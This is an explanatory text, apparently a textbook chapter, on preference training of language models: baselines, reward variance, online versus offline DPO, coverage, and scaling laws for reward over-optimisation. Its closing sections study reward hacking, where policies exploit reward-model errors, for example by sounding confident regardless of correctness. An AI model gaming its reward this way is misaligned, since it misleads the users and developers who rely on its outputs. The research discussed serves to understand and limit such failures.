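The average step never changes, but with rewards of −9 and −10, drawing the better response makes that response less likely. These errors cancel only over many samples. The last row subtracts the average reward of 0.5, called a *baseline*, from the original rewards, and every draw then gives a step in the right direction. A learned reward model can place its scores at any level, and at a different level for each prompt. Without a baseline, that arbitrary level affects how noisy training is.

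PPO estimates the baseline with a separate network, while other methods compute it from several responses to the same prompt. An update that compares two responses uses $r(y)-r(y')$, so any constant added to both rewards cancels, as in the pairwise form of the RLHF gradient. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other samples from each sample's reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's average and then divides by its standard deviation. For example, rewards of 3, 5, 4 and 8 become −1.07, 0, −0.53 and 1.60. Adding 100 to every reward or multiplying every reward by ten would not change these results.

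Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences between rewards, so 0.503, 0.505, 0.504 and 0.508 also become −1.07, 0, −0.53 and 1.60. The policy then learns faster from those differences, whether they are real or just noise in the reward model.

### When an accurate reward model gives slow progress

A baseline removes the effect of the reward's overall level, but progress also depends on how much the rewards vary. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over responses from the current policy. It equals half the average squared reward gap between two such responses. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of response pairs the model ranks correctly, so it doesn't depend on the size of the gaps.

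For a tabular policy, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the score of response $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The absolute values of these terms add up to the reward's average distance from its mean, which can't exceed its standard deviation. So if the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same reward, the gradient is almost zero, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

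Razin and colleagues prove that for language models the time to gain a given amount of reward, true or learned, is at least of order

$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. A small initial gradient isn't enough to prove this, because the gradient could grow quickly. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small, which keeps the gradient small for a while.

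For tabular policies, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher reward than everything else and misorders the rest. The best reward model can depend on the policy, because a model may give clearly different rewards to one policy's responses but similar rewards to another's.

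They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using RLOO and treating an existing reward model as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from UltraFeedback, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the ground-truth rewards without changing their ranking. They put all the rewards on the same scale before comparing them.

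| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one learned reward raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are rough because they come from a handful of reward models, one of them artificial.

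Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the learned rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, an instance of over-optimisation. Higher reward variance makes the policy change faster, but the change may not improve the true reward if the reward model is inaccurate. In a test of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

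When each pair has only one label, DPO starts with large updates even on pairs with nearly equal rewards, and nearly half of those updates go in the wrong direction. Judges split 50.5% to 49.5% between two responses whose rewards differ by 0.02. Averaged over many labels, DPO's initial weight on such a pair is only 0.005, but with a single label it is 0.5 in whichever direction the label points.

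### When online DPO follows the RLHF gradient

The pairwise forms of the two gradients suggest a way to bring them together. Online DPO can take its pairs from the current policy, which leaves the logistic function as the main difference. For small errors,

$$\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r_\theta)\approx\sigma'(\Delta\hat r_\theta)\,(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r_\theta),$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. The bracket on the right is exactly the RLHF weight. The slope is 0.25 when the implicit gap is zero and shrinks as the gap grows, so online DPO gives too little weight to pairs that the policy has already separated.

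A developer can compensate by sampling those pairs more often, in proportion to $1/\sigma'(\Delta\hat r_\theta)$. This weight expands as $1/\sigma'(m)=2+e^{m}+e^{-m}$, and each term corresponds to a simple way of sampling. For the constant term, both responses come from the current policy. For the exponential terms, one response comes from a policy proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1+\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta}$, which is slightly further from the reference than the current policy, and the other comes from a policy proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1-\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$, which is slightly closer to the reference. This mixture is the PILAF sampler.

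Shi and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that with this sampler, the online DPO gradient for a prompt points in the same direction as the RLHF gradient, apart from an error term. The overall size of the step still varies between prompts. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and every implicit gap is within $\delta$ of the true one, the relative error in the weight of any pair is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{6\sqrt3\;\sigma'(R+\delta)}.$$

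The bound grows very quickly with the reward scale. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, $\delta$ can be as large as $R$. The table compares the bound with the actual error for a pair whose true gap is $R$.

| $R$ | Weight that matches RLHF | DPO's weight | Actual shortfall | Theorem's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 1.3% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.231 | 7.6% | 92% |
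| 4 | 1.000 | 0.482 | 52% | more than 100,000% |

At a scale of 4, the theorem's error bound is so loose that it guarantees almost nothing. The actual error is far smaller, but online DPO still gives the largest gaps only about half the required weight.

Shi and colleagues compared RLHF with online DPO on GPT-2-large, using the true reward and a fully trainable policy. RLHF's advantage became clear as the reward scale rose from 0.4 to 1 and then 4, which matches the theorem's prediction.

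The experiment didn't use the sampler from the theorem. With $\beta=0.1$ the exponents are 1.1 and 0.9, so Shi and colleagues considered that sampler close enough to the current policy and sampled from the policy directly. Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by ten, which moves the optimum further from the reference. Online DPO's weights can't grow to match, so it may fall short within a fixed number of updates just because the optimum is further away. The result shows that the two methods progress differently at large reward scales, but not whether the cause is a wrong update direction or steps that are too small.

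*PILAF* (2025) tests the sampler using a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B instead of human annotators. It reports higher reward and lower KL divergence than the alternatives, and savings of over 40% in labels and computation when developers collect new pairs after each pass over the data. Shi and colleagues also suggest using IPO's loss online. That loss is already a squared error, so it needs no correction for the logistic function, but its target is a difference in win probability rather than reward.

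## Training on a fixed dataset or on the model's own samples

Comparisons between DPO and RLHF often change both the loss and the source of the responses. Researchers can use online DPO to study the two separately, because it differs from offline DPO mainly in where the responses come from, and from PPO or GRPO mainly in the loss.

The source of the responses can affect performance more than the choice of loss. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat prompts with offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO. Using DPO on the model's own samples instead of fixed responses raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 30 percentage points. Replacing online DPO with GRPO, which also trains on the model's own samples, lowered the win rate by 8 points.

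These runs used a reward model that other developers had trained, so labelling new samples gave the policy new information about preferences. The advantage of online training is harder to explain when the reward model is trained only on the pairs that offline DPO uses.

### A gain without new preference information

If a developer fits a reward model to 93,000 labelled pairs, then uses it to label new responses sampled from the policy, every new label is calculated from the original 93,000 pairs. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no such calculation can add information about what people prefer. New samples aren't strictly necessary, because in theory a developer could compute the best policy from the reward model alone, working backwards from the last token.

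Swamy and colleagues tested whether online training still helps under these conditions. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. Each model first learned from 117,000 example summaries, which gave the starting policy. For offline DPO, they trained this policy for one pass on about 93,000 human preference pairs. They trained the explicit reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same policy. Online DPO then took four steps:

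1. The policy writes 25 summaries of each post.
2. The reward model ranks them.
3. The best and worst summaries form a new preference pair.
4. DPO trains the policy on the new pairs, with the same loss and hyperparameters as offline DPO.

To save computation, the researchers sampled only once, before the training in step 4. They ran each experiment with three random seeds, and GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts. Online DPO beat offline DPO after the same number of updates. Running a round of online DPO on the finished offline policy also improved it, and beat a second pass over the original pairs. When the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the dataset, online DPO still led by about 10 to 12 points.

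Picking the best and worst of 25 summaries complicates the comparison because it makes the difference in reward within each pair unusually large. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 25 samples differ by 3.9 standard deviations on average, while two random samples differ by 1.1. Clearer pairs might help even if the source of the summaries didn't matter.

The second complication is that each round of online DPO used the policy that had written the samples as its reference. With a tabular policy, exact training and the same reward in both rounds, this gives

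$$\pi_2(y)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

which is what a single round would give with half the value of $\beta$. Some of the gain from adding an online round to offline DPO could therefore come from a weaker penalty. But the extra round also improved a measure that combines fit to the preference data with KL divergence from the reference, and the comparison that started both methods from the same policy doesn't have this problem.

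In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar gap with a different loss, IPO. They compared online and offline training on four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the ground-truth judge and relabelled each dataset. Offline IPO trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. Online IPO trained the same kind of policy on its own samples, labelled by a 770-million-parameter preference model trained on the same relabelled data.

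At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally produced better responses than offline training, and its best policies outperformed the best offline ones on all four datasets. The researchers tuned the offline method more, trying several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for it but only one setting for online training. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the gap comes from a particular loss or a poorly tuned baseline.

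### How much the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap through coverage. They assume that the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy, and measure how well the reference covers another policy $\pi$ by the largest ratio between their probabilities:

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\; C.$$

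*Global coverage* requires this bound to hold for every possible policy, while *local coverage* requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

The ratio matters because a learned reward can be very wrong about rare responses while being accurate on average. Suppose the reference gives a response one time in a million, and the learned reward overrates it by 10. This adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error on the reference's responses. But if the trained policy gives that response half the time, the error affects half of its output.

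Song and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared reward error on responses from the reference policy. The constant $C$ must cover every policy for DPO, but only policies near the reference for RLHF.

An example with three responses shows how a policy can minimize the DPO loss and still do badly on the KL-regularized objective. Suppose the reference gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. A and B both have a reward of zero, and $\beta = 0.1$, so the best policy is the reference. Suppose another policy's implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by 0.1. It gives A and B about 18% of the time each, which leaves about 63% for C. The difference between the implicit rewards of A and B is still zero, as it should be, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But the policy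 often gives a response that the reference never gives, so its KL divergence from the reference is infinite and its score on the objective is minus infinity.

A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the KL divergence would be finite in practice. If the reference model produced C one time in a million, the divergence would be about 8 and the penalty about 0.8, which is still a large loss for a policy that fits the data perfectly. The example proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Likelihood displacement, in which both responses in a pair lose probability to others, shows that DPO can move a policy in this direction.

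RLHF avoids the problem because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If C became common, it would appear in those samples and incur a large penalty. This works only if the learned reward is bounded, since an infinite reward for C would outweigh any penalty. Developers often clip or normalise a reward model's scores, but DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound.

If the scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy's expected reward can exceed the reference's by at most $2R$. The best policy must also score at least as well as the reference on the objective, so its KL divergence can't exceed $2R/\beta$. The ratio of its probabilities to the reference's is at most $e^{2R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$, this limit is about 7.4 when $\beta = 1$ and about 485 million when $\beta = 0.1$. A bound multiplied by the larger number guarantees almost nothing. Song and colleagues acknowledge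 that a limited KL divergence can still allow exponentially large ratios, so their guarantee for RLHF is useful only if local coverage is reasonably good.

A policy can also improve by moving towards responses outside the dataset. Song and colleagues show this with a policy equivalent to the one-parameter policy used earlier to explain misspecification. Its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$ for A, $e^{-\theta}$ for B and 1 for C. Suppose the data contain only comparisons of C with B, and C wins 73% of them. With $\beta = 1$, DPO sets $\theta$ to 1. C falls from 33% to 24% and B to 9%, while A, which nobody has judged, rises to 67%. The developer wants both judged responses to fall like this if A is the best response, but the same data and loss produce a bad policy if A is the worst.

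### Adding unlabelled samples to DPO

If the missing KL penalty causes DPO's problems, a developer can add one without training a reward model. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization, or HyPO, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

One hybrid method computes the DPO loss on pairs from the fixed dataset at each step, then samples new responses from the current policy to estimate the KL penalty. Nobody labels these responses, so they provide information only about where the policy has put its probability, not about preferences.

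On the summarisation task, HyPO raised the win rate over DPO's from 42.2% to 46.4% with Pythia 1.4B and from 44.4% to 50.5% with Pythia 2.8B. It also reduced the KL divergence from the reference model, from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger. When the researchers trained the larger model for five passes over the data, HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did.

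The gains were smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the researchers trained only the last four layers on UltraFeedback. HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the original model. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, the three models' averages were within half a point of each other.

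These results support the coverage explanation, since the unlabelled samples improved the policy without adding preference data. HyPO's win rate on summarisation was still lower than published win rates for PPO. Swamy and colleagues conclude that weak regularisation contributes to the gap but can't explain all of it. They add that some offline methods do well without a reference policy, and that their own online and offline runs used the same regulariser.

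The last point is weaker than it seems, because DPO's regulariser acts through the responses in the training pairs. The human pairs in the summarisation data came from many different policies, while the online pairs came from the policy used as the reference. The same regulariser may therefore constrain the policy better in online training, as the coverage argument would lead us to expect.

### Why the order of the data matters

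Tang and colleagues tested whether broad coverage is enough for offline training to do well, using all the responses from successful online runs. They saved every pair from these runs, along with its label. Training a new policy on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy starts with the same weights and makes the same updates. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again.

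The shuffled data contained the same prompts, responses and labels, but policies trained on it were generally little better than those trained on the original dataset. The exception was general chat, where shuffled data came much closer to matching online training. Light shuffling did little harm on its own, so the samples don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

The experiment shows that a varied dataset isn't enough. It doesn't refute Song and colleagues' argument, because a policy trained on shuffled data can drift towards responses that the online run never produced and that nothing in the data would penalise.

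Tang and colleagues also built a dataset of responses generated by the final policies of their online runs and labeled by the true judge. These responses were much better than the starting policy's own, but offline training on them barely improved that policy. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting policy. A comparison between two excellent summaries may not help a policy that would never generate either of them.

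The loss affects how much the order of the data matters. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss that only raises the probability of the preferred response, without lowering the other's. With this loss, shuffled online data did about as well as online training. A likely reason for the difference is that losses such as IPO and DPO can move probability to responses outside the pair, which only new samples would reveal. Online training still beat training on the original dataset in most cases.

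Tang and colleagues tried policies with up to 11 billion parameters and found that larger policies reduced the gap but didn't close it. As size increased, training on shuffled online data caught up with online training on two of three tasks, while training on the original dataset caught up more slowly.

### How often to collect new samples

Lanchantin and colleagues measured how old the samples can be before performance drops. They trained one copy of the model and generated responses with a second, and copied the trained weights to the second after every $s$ training updates. Training is fully online when $s = 1$, *semi-online* when $s$ is larger, and offline when the weights are never copied after the start. The offline runs also used responses from the model's starting version, so the comparison isolates the effect of the samples' age.

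A program checked the final answers to maths problems, and a public reward model scored the chat responses. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 set of maths problems and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | Unstable |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 81.6% |
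| DPO, $s = 5$ | Not tested | 78.7% |
| DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

On maths, samples up to 100 updates old worked as well as new ones, with differences between the online and semi-online runs within the margin of error. On chat, samples up to 10 updates old gave almost the same result as fully online training. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates made a full pass, and the researchers found $s = 100$ too unstable. How long samples stay useful probably depends on how far the policy moves as well as on the number of updates.

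The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less than how recently the samples were generated, and neither loss did better in every comparison. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO scored 54.3, online DPO 50.4, and offline DPO 38.2.

Semi-online training can be faster, because the copy of the model that generates responses can answer all the prompts for the next $s$ updates in parallel while the other copy trains. When the researchers kept the reference model fixed during online DPO on maths, responses sometimes became much shorter and accuracy fell. Updating the reference model along with the generating copy reduced this risk, but it also lets the policy move further from the starting model, as in Swamy and colleagues' second round. In the online and semi-online maths runs, the policy's next-token choices became much less varied, and a bonus for variety did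 not reliably prevent this.

The reward model and the answer checker both added outside information, so these experiments can't explain how online training helps without such information. They do show that semi-online training can keep most of the benefit, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling is harmless.

### Extra prompts and narrower data

Redundant samples might still make a good policy easier to find, just as a Sudoku is easier to solve with more squares filled in, even when the original squares already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts in online DPO by adding posts from the earlier fine-tuning stage, with labels from the same reward model. The win rate barely changed. The number of redundant samples therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, though samples drawn from the policy as it changes could still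 help.

Swamy and colleagues also tested whether online training helps because reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human pairs came from many different policies, so they replaced these pairs with a narrower dataset in which their starting policy wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o picked the winner. A round of online DPO still improved the offline policy, which it should not have done if the benefit depended on varied data.

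In the same experiment, online DPO only roughly matched offline DPO when both started from the original policy. Swamy and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since online DPO was only replacing GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's on similar samples. In the main experiment, however, online DPO outperformed offline DPO from the same starting point. The main difference was that offline DPO had been trained there on other policies' responses. This suggests that a sizeable part of the original gap came from which policies generated the offline responses, and that the large differences within the best-of-25 pairs were not enough to give online DPO an advantage.

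### Explicit rewards were more accurate

Online training could also help because explicit rewards are often more accurate than implicit rewards on new responses. To separate the effect of token-wise scoring from that of the reference model, Swamy and colleagues trained three rewards from the same starting policy: an explicit reward, DPO's implicit reward, and a token-wise reward that sums the policy's log-probabilities without a reference model.

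The explicit reward was the most accurate on held-out human preference pairs, and DPO's implicit reward was the least accurate. The researchers then used each reward to choose the best of $N$ summaries written by the starting policy or by the offline DPO policy. As $N$ grew, GPT-4o's ranking of the summaries chosen by each reward matched the order of the rewards' accuracy on the human pairs.

This is a plausible source of better labels for online DPO. Swamy and colleagues don't consider it a full explanation, because it doesn't explain why three networks with the same starting weights and data would differ in accuracy even on familiar kinds of response.

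Accuracy at ranking pairs is also a poor guide to how well a policy writes. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the dataset correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses. An online policy learns from a constantly changing set of responses, so training does little to make it good at classifying old ones.

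### The generation-verification hypothesis

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas finding the route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. They suggest that many language tasks have a similar *generation-verification gap*, in which a good reward is a simpler function than the policy that maximises it.

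The hypothesis is that such a gap exists for the task, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. If both are true, the reward model will tend to find a simple reward that fits the labels. Reinforcement learning, or online DPO in these experiments, then turns that reward into a policy. The full procedure therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO searches among all policies.

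Suppose a model class contains a million policies, and only a thousand of them are optimal for a simple reward. In standard learning theory, the number of labels needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so narrowing the candidates to those thousand would roughly halve the number of labels needed.

The hypothesis needs its second part because, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions, both methods have the same number of candidates. The advantage appears only if training favours simple rewards over complicated ones. Researchers have proposed several reasons why it might, including that gradient descent tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, but there is no agreed theory.

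Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would reach the same policy as two-stage training if it searched only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the exact optimum for the learned reward and that the policy found by the restricted search corresponds to a simple reward. They know of no practical way to restrict the search without learning the reward first. On this account, new samples matter because they help convert a reward into a policy, though they add no information.

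### Tests where the gap should shrink

Swamy and colleagues first tested whether judging summaries is easier than writing them. They used reward models of different sizes to choose the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that even a small network can learn which summaries the judge prefers, but it doesn't show how large a network must be to write one.

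One experiment was meant to make writing summaries about as easy as judging them, by limiting each summary to two words. With so few tokens, a policy needs little planning, and its probabilities follow almost directly from the rewards. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by only about 1 point, as the hypothesis predicts.

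But there are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. There are also fewer other outputs to which a policy can shift probability. The coverage explanation therefore predicts a smaller gap for short summaries too.

In a second experiment, the researchers made judging harder by replacing the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. To judge summaries accurately by this measure, a reward model would need to know the reference summary for each post, and a model that knew that summary could write it out. Online DPO did not improve on offline DPO, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly, which showed that the policy had room to improve.

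Another, simpler explanation for this result is that the reward model's scores were probably inaccurate, because it can't predict the exact wording of a reference summary for a post outside its training data. Online training with inaccurate labels would help little, whatever the reason it usually works better. Both experiments could have contradicted the hypothesis and didn't, but neither result supports it over the main alternatives.

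The hypothesis also predicts that the gap would vanish with unlimited labels, because the data would then completely determine the best policy. But the lead stayed steady at 10 to 12 points. Swamy and colleagues reply that 93,000 pairs may be far too few to determine how to write a good summary. That is reasonable, but it means this test neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis.

The tie on the narrower dataset is harder to explain. Judging summaries should still have been easier than writing them, so the hypothesis seems to predict a win for online DPO from the same starting policy. In Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, implicit rewards correctly identified valid routes that their own policies never produced, so the difficulty of generation may not be why implicit rewards are less accurate on summaries.

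### If the hypothesis is wrong

The advantage of online training does not depend on this explanation. Tang and colleagues found it with a different loss, different models and several datasets, and HyPO achieved part of it without a reward model. Sampling adds no preference information, but other mechanisms could still account for the advantage, because a real network trained for a limited number of steps extracts less from the labels than a perfect learner could.

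The earlier example of a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" shows how sampling from the model could help. If that model had written a new answer after the update, it would probably have written "Yes". A reward model fitted to the same pair might have scored that answer poorly, and the next update would have corrected the mistake. This correction requires no new label, only a reasonable score from the reward model for a response outside its data.

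Explicit rewards may be more accurate for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of writing. For example, Razin and colleagues describe how they depend less on exact wording. This would explain why the explicit reward was more accurate in Swamy and colleagues' experiments without assuming that it was a simpler function.

A policy may also improve by scoring its own samples. When Swamy and colleagues used DPO's implicit reward to choose among the DPO policy's own summaries, the win rate rose, though less than with an explicit reward. If that result holds up, new samples can provide some of their benefit without a separate verifier. But Tang and colleagues found that their IPO policies ranked pairs of their own responses no better than chance. The two tests differ in loss, model and selection method, so the disagreement is unresolved.

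Running online DPO twice from the same policy, once with labels from the explicit reward and once with labels from DPO's implicit reward, would help test whether simple verifiers are the main source of the gain. If they are, the second run should improve little. Longer tasks would be a less informative test. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap in extended conversations and in tasks where a model takes many actions, because these require more planning. But longer outputs are also harder for a fixed dataset to cover, so poor coverage could also explain a larger gap.

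## Reward hacking in explicit and implicit rewards

Online training relies on a reward model to score responses that were not in its training data. When the reward model scores some of them too highly, training makes the policy produce more of them. This is *reward hacking*, and it can lead to *over-optimisation*, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Offline DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the quality of its policies can fall in much the same way.

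### How errors enter each method

In two-stage RLHF, training pushes the policy toward responses that a frozen reward model scores highly. A high score can come from a good response or from a large error, so training selects for both. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 25 responses then scores about 2.8 above average, but only about 1.4 of that is quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that if this selection for error were the only problem, true quality would still rise with the score, just more slowly.

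Quality falls only if errors in the reward depend on the kind of response the policy writes. A reward model might have learned to score confident answers higher because they were usually better in its training data. Confidence stops indicating quality once the policy sounds confident about everything, including things it gets wrong.

Offline DPO's learned reward is the implicit reward. Training computes it only for responses in the dataset, so it does not search for other responses with high reward. But in likelihood displacement, both responses in a pair can lose probability to responses outside the dataset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) shows that the DPO loss can have infinitely many minima that give probability to such responses.

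In another experiment, a small network was trained on a single preference between two paths through a tree, with three choices at each step. The methods tested were DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method whose loss reaches zero once the implicit reward margin reaches 1. All three moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, while both paths in the pair became less likely. The loss did nothing to keep probability away from those other paths, so they gained it without any reward model overrating them.

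Online DPO brings back the search for responses that the reward model or judge overrates. Such a response wins its comparisons, so it becomes more likely and appears in more pairs. Choosing the best and worst of 25 samples, as Swamy and colleagues did, strengthens this selection. However, the label records only which response won, so an extremely high score has no more effect than one just high enough to win.

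### Measuring the decline

Tracking true quality throughout many training runs would take a huge number of human labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard instead of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the policy's gold score.

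They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, normally without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Both curves rise, peak and fall. According to the formulas, the best-of-$n$ gain disappears completely at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and the reinforcement learning gain at about 7.4 times.

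Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the divergence is about 10. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score and reduced its decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data didn't help, but four times as much data did. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the larger policy was no quicker to exploit the proxy.

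Adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did raise the proxy score at the same distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

These curves are a baseline from 2022, and the experiment leaves out some difficulties of human feedback. The gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as the winner, so the labels contained no noise. It was also the same general kind of network as the proxies. A proxy trained on human labels might make errors that are easier or harder to exploit.

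### How far a given dataset can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

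$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the proportion of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a policy close to the reference can't concentrate on the best responses. The second applies because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest.

If every response is relevant, increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the second limit by only 38%, from $3.9\sigma$ to $5.4\sigma$. A developer should therefore let the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the dataset size.

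To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. But $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ had a clearer advantage when the labels were noise-free. The evidence that the peak score grows slowly is therefore strong, but the exact form is less certain.

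The researchers found the peak described by the law by looking at the gold score, so a developer without a gold model wouldn't know where to stop. The theory also treats each response's reward as unrelated to the others, while a real reward model generalises between similar responses. The researchers only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so it is not yet known whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning or DPO follows the same law.

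### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues looked for over-optimisation in offline training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and used the win rate in place of a gold score.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When $\beta$ let the policy move far, the win rate often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. The policy had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated training on the same examples can't explain the decline.

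The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. The larger models did much better. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference than the other losses, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. SLiC behaved much like DPO even though its loss gives no gradient for a pair once the margin reaches 1, so limiting the margin is not enough by itself to prevent over-optimisation.

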